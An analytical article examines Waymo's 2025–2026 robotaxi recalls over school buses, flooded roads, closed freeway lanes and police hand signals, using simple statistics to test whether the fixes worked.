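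The explanation does not cover every incident. Waymo linked only 12 citations to this behaviour, the earliest on 25 September, while Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by the time of the fix. The filing gives no cause for the others, and any that happened in August or early September occurred before most cars had the faulty release.

NewsNation describes videos of Waymo cars that failed to stop for school buses at all. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reports that in the 19 December incident, the car slowed but did not come to a complete stop as an adult and a child crossed in front of it. The car may never have recognised the bus's signals, or it may have yielded to the two pedestrians as it would anywhere else, without applying the school-bus rule. Changing the order of two priorities might not fix either fault.

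### The wrong answer on 12 January

The best-documented failure after the fix involved a human. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs it from video. Just before 8 a.m., in clear weather, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

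Three ordinary cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, with another car behind it.

The question shows that the software had at least identified the right answer as a possibility. Either it was uncertain, or Waymo had designed it to ask regardless. The preliminary report does not say which, or what the assistant could see. Since the car moved only after the reply, a better detector would have helped mainly by making the question unnecessary. A simpler safeguard would be for the car to ignore a "No" while its own cameras still register a stop arm.

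Rare human errors can cause a substantial failure rate. Suppose the cars request help at 1 school bus in 20, and assistants answer wrongly 1 time in 200. The cars would then illegally pass a bus once in every 4,000 encounters, even if the driving software never made a mistake.

The NTSB's investigation began on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026). The board is also examining a 14 January incident involving a bus on a special-needs route. It has not determined a probable cause for any of the incidents. NHTSA had already asked about remote assistance in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), including the criteria the software or an assistant uses to decide that a car may pass a stopped bus.

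### Two cars, seven buses and four hours

In early December 2025, the Austin school district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session with two Waymo cars, according to School Transportation News. Hafezizadeh said that, unfortunately, Waymo had "another two or three violations" afterward.

He described the session as a test of the software. Waymo called it "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions" in its statement to The Independent, and said it was still reviewing what it had learned. If Waymo's description is right, the later violations don't show that the session failed, because recordings don't affect how the cars drive until engineers have used them in a new release. But collecting light patterns suggests that Waymo was still working on recognising the signals, weeks after a recall remedy that dealt mainly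 with what the car does once it has recognised them.

The session was also far too short to prove that a fix worked. If each car approached a bus every two minutes, the two cars made 240 approaches. Even if all 240 had gone perfectly, the true failure rate could still have been 1 in 100.

### How many clean encounters are enough

That conclusion follows from a simple calculation. If a car fails in a share p of its encounters, and the encounters are independent, the chance of no failures in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

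(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 240 clean approaches the bound is 1 in 80. To show a failure rate below 1 in 5,000, Waymo would need 15,000 encounters without a single failure.

Each failure along the way makes the test longer.

| Failures seen | Upper bound on the failure rate | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 5,000 |
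|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 15,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 23,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 31,500 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 38,800 |

A good system can fail this test by bad luck. If its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, half the allowed rate, it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 15,000 encounters without a failure. The encounters also have to resemble those the fleet will meet, because driving past the same bus 15,000 times would mostly show that the car can handle that bus.

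A large fleet could encounter enough stopped school buses to test a fix. If Waymo's cars met one every 2,000 miles (an invented figure), two million miles a week would give 1,000 encounters a week, and 15,000 would take about four months of school. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had met a stopped school bus, but no answer is public.

Waymo's statement that none of these incidents led to a collision offers little reassurance. Austin had counted 24 illegal passes by mid-January, and by the same rule, no collisions in 24 passes gives an upper bound of about 12 per cent on the chance of a collision per pass. The real chance is surely far lower, since the cars can still detect and brake for a child they can see, but this record alone doesn't establish that. A child can also appear too late for braking to prevent a collision. On 23 January, in a separate case that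 NHTSA (2026) is investigating, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said the injuries were minor.

Phil Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo put its operations ahead of safety by continuing to drive while incidents recurred week after week. The district's proposal would have suspended Waymo's service in Austin for about eight hours a day, including both rush hours. But it would have kept the cars away from most school buses until there was some evidence that the fix worked. At the time, Waymo had little evidence beyond its own assurance.

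### Regression tests for a car that is already waiting

Waymo's August release introduced a regression, which regression testing is meant to catch. In these tests, a developer runs every new release through a library of situations that the software once handled correctly, and holds the release back if any result gets worse. After each real failure, engineers add that case to the library so that a later release can't reintroduce the failure unnoticed.

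A test library with many school bus scenarios could still have missed this regression if each test ended once the car had stopped, because cars running the August release stopped and then drove on. A useful test has to run until the bus retracts its stop arm, and fail the software if the car moves before then. It also has to use a simulator that responds to the car's actions rather than a recording.

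The tests also need to vary, for example in how long the bus stands, which way the car is facing, how the lights flash and whether other drivers pass illegally, as four did in front of the Waymo car on East Oltorf Street. They should include cases where the car ought to move, such as a bus with its signals off. Otherwise the easiest way to pass the tests would be to avoid driving near buses. Some of the test cases should stay hidden from the engineers who write the fix.

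Waymo says it successfully validated the November update before installing it, but does not say how. During the installation, some cars ran the new software and others the old for 12 days, on the same streets and in the same school weeks. Comparing the two groups' failures per encounter would have shown the update's effect, because little else differed between them. Waymo may have made this comparison, but the filing does not include it.

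### What a majority of incidents means

The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though NHTSA states that most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix on 17 November 2025. The query opened 50 weeks later, and perhaps 35 of those weeks were in term time. If the weekly rate had stayed the same, about four-fifths of the incidents would have come after the fix. If only just over half did, the weekly rate fell by almost three-quarters, and the rate per bus encountered fell by even more if the fleet was meeting more buses.

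NHTSA has not published the share. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the opening document lists eight citations from Austin and that the total is confidential. If the total includes all 19 of Austin's early violations, there must be at least 20 later incidents, many more than news reports describe. Waymo may also have searched its records more thoroughly once NHTSA began asking, which would raise the later count without any change in the driving.

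In Austin's public record, violations averaged 1.5 a week before the fix. There were six in the eight weeks after it, counting the one on 14 January. If schools were closed for three of those weeks, the old rate would have produced seven or eight in the other five. A difference that small could easily be chance, so the record gives little support to Waymo's claim of "material improvement" since the update.

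Comparisons with human drivers have the same problem. NewsNation reports that the district had mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations since August 2025, of which Waymo's 19 violations would be about 0.3 per cent. That is better than the average driver if Waymo's cars made up 1 per cent of the traffic meeting stopped buses, but almost three times the average rate if they made up 0.1 per cent. A district police official told FOX 7 Austin that about 98 per cent of cited drivers did not get a second citation that term. Waymo's repeated violations look bad beside that figure partly because a fleet meets far more buses than one person does. The comparison is fairer as a test of whether drivers and Waymo corrected the behaviour, because an effective fix should reach every car at once.

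### No citations since March

In reply to the query, Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Nobody has confirmed this independently. Incidents can also go uncited, because a citation requires a camera and someone to review the film. In the first incident in Waymo's chronology, a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on. Waymo found this incident through its own monitoring, and it led to no citation.

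The claim would still be meaningful if accurate. There were roughly 20 weeks of school from the end of March to early November, and at the old rate Austin would have had about 30 violations in that time. If there were none, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the new rate at 0.15 a week, a tenth of the old rate. This assumes that the district kept reviewing its video as before and that Waymo's cars encountered as many buses.

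The claim is better evidence for Waymo's current software than for the recall. If the incidents stopped in March, most of those NHTSA counted must have happened in the 13 or so school weeks between the fix and mid-March. Fewer happened in the nine weeks before the fix, so the weekly rate that winter was at least two-thirds of the autumn rate. If Waymo's account is right, the November update probably achieved little, and most of the improvement came from something the company changed later. Waymo has not said publicly what that was.

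## Flooded roads, closed freeway lanes and police hand signals

In many of the school-bus incidents, the car stopped correctly and then moved too early. In 2026 Waymo also recalled its fleet over flooded roads, closed freeway lanes and hand signals from police. In the flood and hand-signal cases, the car again detected what mattered but then responded wrongly. The freeway cases are less clear, and they recurred after Waymo installed a fix.

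### The car that slowed down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. In its recall filing, Waymo says the car detected "potentially untraversable" water and continued at reduced speed. Traffic Technology Today reports that the flood carried the car into Salado Creek and that it was found downstream four days later. Another empty Waymo car had to be rescued from high water in the same city on 4 April.

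A car can detect water without being able to measure its depth. A camera 2 metres above the ground views water 40 metres ahead at an angle of about 3 degrees, where a smooth surface reflects about three-quarters of the light. The image shows mostly reflected sky and trees, and mud usually hides what would otherwise be visible below the surface. A smooth surface also reflects much of a lidar's light away from the car, so the lidar may record few points there.

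A map that includes the height of the road could help. The depth at any point is roughly

h = z(edge) − z(road),

where z(edge) is the height of the road where the water begins and z(road) is its height at that point. If the road falls by 5 per cent for 12 metres beyond the edge, the water there is 60 centimetres deep. But the flood may have washed away part of the road since Waymo mapped it. The filing doesn't say whether the software estimates depth at all.

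The depth estimate would have to be accurate, because cars float. Suppose a car weighs 2.2 tonnes and covers 9 square metres of ground. Every 10 centimetres of water above its floor supports about 900 kilograms, so a watertight car would float once the water was about 25 centimetres above its floor. Real cars leak and are not box-shaped, but they lose grip before they float, and a current can then push them sideways. If the estimate is 20 centimetres too low, the car could drive into water deep enough to carry it away.

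Slowing down is the right response to a puddle, where most of the danger comes from speed, but it hardly helps in water deep enough to float the car. A planner that can't distinguish the two may slow down as a compromise between driving on and stopping, which in deep water is nearly as bad as driving on. Slowing down does give the sensors more time, but this is useful only if the car then stops at the water's edge whenever it lacks good evidence that the water is shallow.

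Waymo says the defect occurs on "higher speed roadways" but does not explain why. Its software may have avoided a full stop there because stopping in a fast lane risks a rear-end collision.

On the day of the San Antonio incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict its 3,791 cars when and where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. The filing describes this as an interim remedy. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), told Waymo to file an amended report once it could describe the final remedy.

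In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its robotaxis were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. This happened despite the April restrictions, which may not have covered some of those streets because their speeds were too low.

### Thirteen cars in closed freeway lanes

The first freeway recall covers two groups of incidents, which Waymo describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Phoenix had one incident on 11 April and five on 19 April. In each, a car failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

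Twelve of the 13 incidents therefore happened on two days. Several cars probably came to the same closures and made the same mistake, much as two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup in 2023.

Waymo attributes the Bay Area incidents to one or both of two causes. One is that the software failed to recognise the construction zone, which is a perception fault. The other is "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", which is a response fault, because a car may have recognised the closure and crossed into it anyway to avoid something else. Waymo doesn't name the other hazards or say how many cars had each fault. The cars' logs could distinguish these faults by showing whether the software had marked the lane as closed before the car crossed the cones.

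A car can detect the cones along a freeway closure and still drive into the closed lane. The cones can stand 30 metres or more apart, which leaves room to drive between them, and the lane behind them is often the emptiest one in view. A planner looking for free space to get away from a merging truck may therefore choose that lane. An occupancy network would also classify it as free, because the cones show that the lane is closed but barely block it, and the workers may be several hundred metres further on.

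Elliot Slade, a passenger in San Francisco that May, told CBS News that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance when his car sped up. His account fits a failure to recognise the construction zone better than a decision to use it as an escape route, though a passenger can't know what the software had detected.

Waymo stopped freeway driving on 19 May. On 16 June it began installing a software update that addressed both causes. The update was better at recognising freeway construction zones, ranked them above other hazards, and slowed the car if it might be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information on planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and all 3,871 cars had the update by 29 June.

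### The incidents return in October

Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times. On 6 November, Waymo made a change to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) calls the change a software update. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, describes it as a limit on where the cars could operate, which fits the quoted words better. Three days after the change, three more cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed.

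On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo from running them on any freeway in the state. It called Waymo's cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The DMV pointed to three cars that drove into a closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* dates that incident to 5 November, so these were apparently not the three cars of 9 November.

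The DMV also cited an incident on Interstate 280 on 6 November. The highway patrol was conducting a traffic break, in which patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). A Waymo car tried to pass them. It briefly used the shoulder before police blocked its way, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

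In a traffic break, the road beyond the patrol cars is clear and no sign or cone closes it, so a driver has to infer from the way the police are driving that nobody may pass. The June update improved how Waymo's cars respond to emergency vehicles, but according to the filing, only when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. The reports don't mention a construction zone at the traffic break, so the update may not have applied.

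Rules the DMV adopted on 28 April allowed it to ban Waymo from freeways without suspending the company's whole service, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). The order has no end date. Waymo has to show that its corrections work, including that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

Waymo then halted freeway trips in the rest of the country. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On 19 November, Waymo filed a second freeway recall, 26E086, which covers 4,488 cars. Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on the remedy as of 30 November.

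The incidents returned in autumn, so the June update was not enough, though it may still have helped. There were 13 incidents in 38 days in spring and 11 in 40 days in autumn, but neither count gives a failure rate without the number of closures the cars passed in each period. The published accounts mention no incidents between late June and the end of September. If there were none, something may have changed in October, such as the software or the number of night-time closures. Alternatively, Waymo may have started its count only on 1 October.

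### An officer hidden behind traffic

The other recall of 19 November, 26E087, followed a crash on 8 May at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then hid the officer. When the intersection looked clear, the car moved forward without a signal to go and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Tiền Phong reports that Waymo traced the fault to software that didn't reliably retain an officer's command while the officer was out of view, and that the company knows of no other collision from this fault.

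Driving software needs to store information about things it can no longer detect. A tracker usually keeps a missing object for a short time, estimates where it has gone, and deletes it if it does not reappear. That works for a cyclist who passes behind a van. But if the software stores an officer's command as part of the tracker's record of the officer, deleting that record also deletes the command.

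The software should treat an empty spot differently from a hidden one. Suppose it calculates a 99 per cent chance that an officer is standing at a certain place, and it detects a visible officer in 95 per cent of images. If it has a clear view and detects nobody, the chance that the officer is still there falls to 83 per cent. After a second such image, it falls to 20 per cent, assuming that misses are independent. If a van blocks the view, detecting nobody is not evidence that the officer has left, so the chance should stay at about 99 per cent.

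A program that records only "no officer detected" can't tell whether the officer is absent or hidden from view. To distinguish the two, it also has to work out which parts of the scene are hidden. Lidar makes this fairly easy, since a pulse that hits the side of a van gives no information about the space behind it, and the program can mark that space as hidden.

Even an officer who is still there may have changed the command. If officers hold traffic for 30 seconds on average, and are equally likely to release it at any moment, the chance of a release during a three-second gap in the view is

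1 − exp(−3/30) ≈ 10 per cent.

A car that moved off after such a gap would therefore disobey the officer about nine times in ten. In the May crash, the crossing traffic was further evidence that the command still applied, because the officer was presumably holding the Waymo car to let that traffic through.

If the other vehicle was behind the obstruction the whole time, the car never detected it, so better memory would not have helped. The planner can only assume that a hidden space might contain a moving vehicle, and edge forward slowly enough to stop. Obeying the officer would have protected the car without that assumption.

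A car can't keep following an officer's command forever either, because the officer might leave while hidden from view, and the car would keep waiting at the intersection after the ordinary signals applied again. It could follow the command until it sees the officer give another one, clearly sees that no one is standing where the officer was, or gets an answer from remote staff.

The Cruise car that hit an articulated bus had the opposite fault, because it relied too much on its forecast for the bus's hidden front section. In both cases, the software should keep its estimate of a hidden object until it gets new evidence, then update it.

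Waymo began sending out the fix in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash. AutoSpies reports that the filing came later partly because Waymo and NHTSA had been discussing how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control. No test results are public. With only one known collision before the update, a period without another would be weak evidence that the fix works. A more useful measure would be how often a car stopped by an officer starts moving before the officer releases it, whether or not it hits anything.

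### Software, maps and staying off the road

Waymo used three kinds of remedy in these recalls, sometimes together.

| Remedy | How fast Waymo applied it | What it can fix | What it concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed software | Freeway zones: 42 days from the Bay Area incidents to the whole fleet. Hand signals: six months | The behaviour itself, wherever the situation occurs | The old software was wrong |
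| Updated maps | Flooding: the same day | Hazards in places that Waymo already knows about | The car can't yet be trusted to judge those places by itself |
| Narrower operational design domain | Flooding: the same day. Freeways in November: two days after the last reported incidents | Every failure in the conditions it excludes | The system can't yet do that kind of driving safely enough |

The number of incidents to expect over a period is roughly

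N(1 − r)p,

where N is the number of hazards the fleet would otherwise meet, r is the share that restrictions keep it away from, and p is the chance of failure at each of the rest. New software lowers p. A narrower domain raises r. A map can do either, because it can warn the car about a place or route it elsewhere. If the fleet would meet 1,000 closures and p is 1 in 100, ten incidents are likely. A restriction that avoids 90 per cent of the closures reduces that to one, and a complete ban reduces it to none, however bad the software is.

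Unlike taking every car off the freeway, a partial restriction depends on accurate information about hazards. Waymo has to predict where and when roads will flood, and know about closures in advance. It therefore relies partly on weather forecasts or lists of roadworks to avoid hazards that the car handled badly, and these can also be wrong. This may be why three more cars entered closed lanes after the change of 6 November.

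Restrictions also remove the evidence needed to tell whether the software has improved. A fleet that stays off freeways will have no freeway incidents, whatever the value of p. Waymo told CBS News that it would continue freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel, so it can still collect that evidence without relying on the software alone.

### How Waymo can be safer overall and still need these recalls

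Waymo says its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) offers some outside support for the general claim. The newspaper's analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added cars. Both can be true because if crashes triple while mileage quadruples, the rate falls by a quarter.

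The safety claim is compatible with the recalls too. Waymo says it reduces the crashes that come from "human impairment, distraction, or error". Software doesn't get drunk or look at a phone, so it can avoid a large share of the crashes that people cause and still make mistakes that few people would. Suppose human drivers covering Waymo's mileage would have 100 serious crashes, of which an average of 0.1 would happen in closed lanes. If Waymo's cars had five, including one in a closed lane, they would be 95 per cent safer overall and ten times worse in closed lanes. (Apart from the 95 per cent, these figures are invented. There is no public count of how often human drivers enter closed lanes.)

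Crash statistics also leave out most of the incidents behind these recalls. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo said the closed-lane incidents in the November recall involved no reported collisions or injuries, so they don't count towards its injury rate. But 11 entries without a collision are too few to show that entering closed lanes is safe. By the method used earlier for school buses, the chance of a collision on each entry could still be as high as 24 per cent.

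Most of Waymo's mileage probably also comes from slower roads, because the company began offering freeway rides only in late 2025 and has halted them twice since. A good average from city streets is weak evidence of how a car will respond when it approaches a road crew at 60 mph. California's order reflects that difference by banning Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but allowing them on surface streets.
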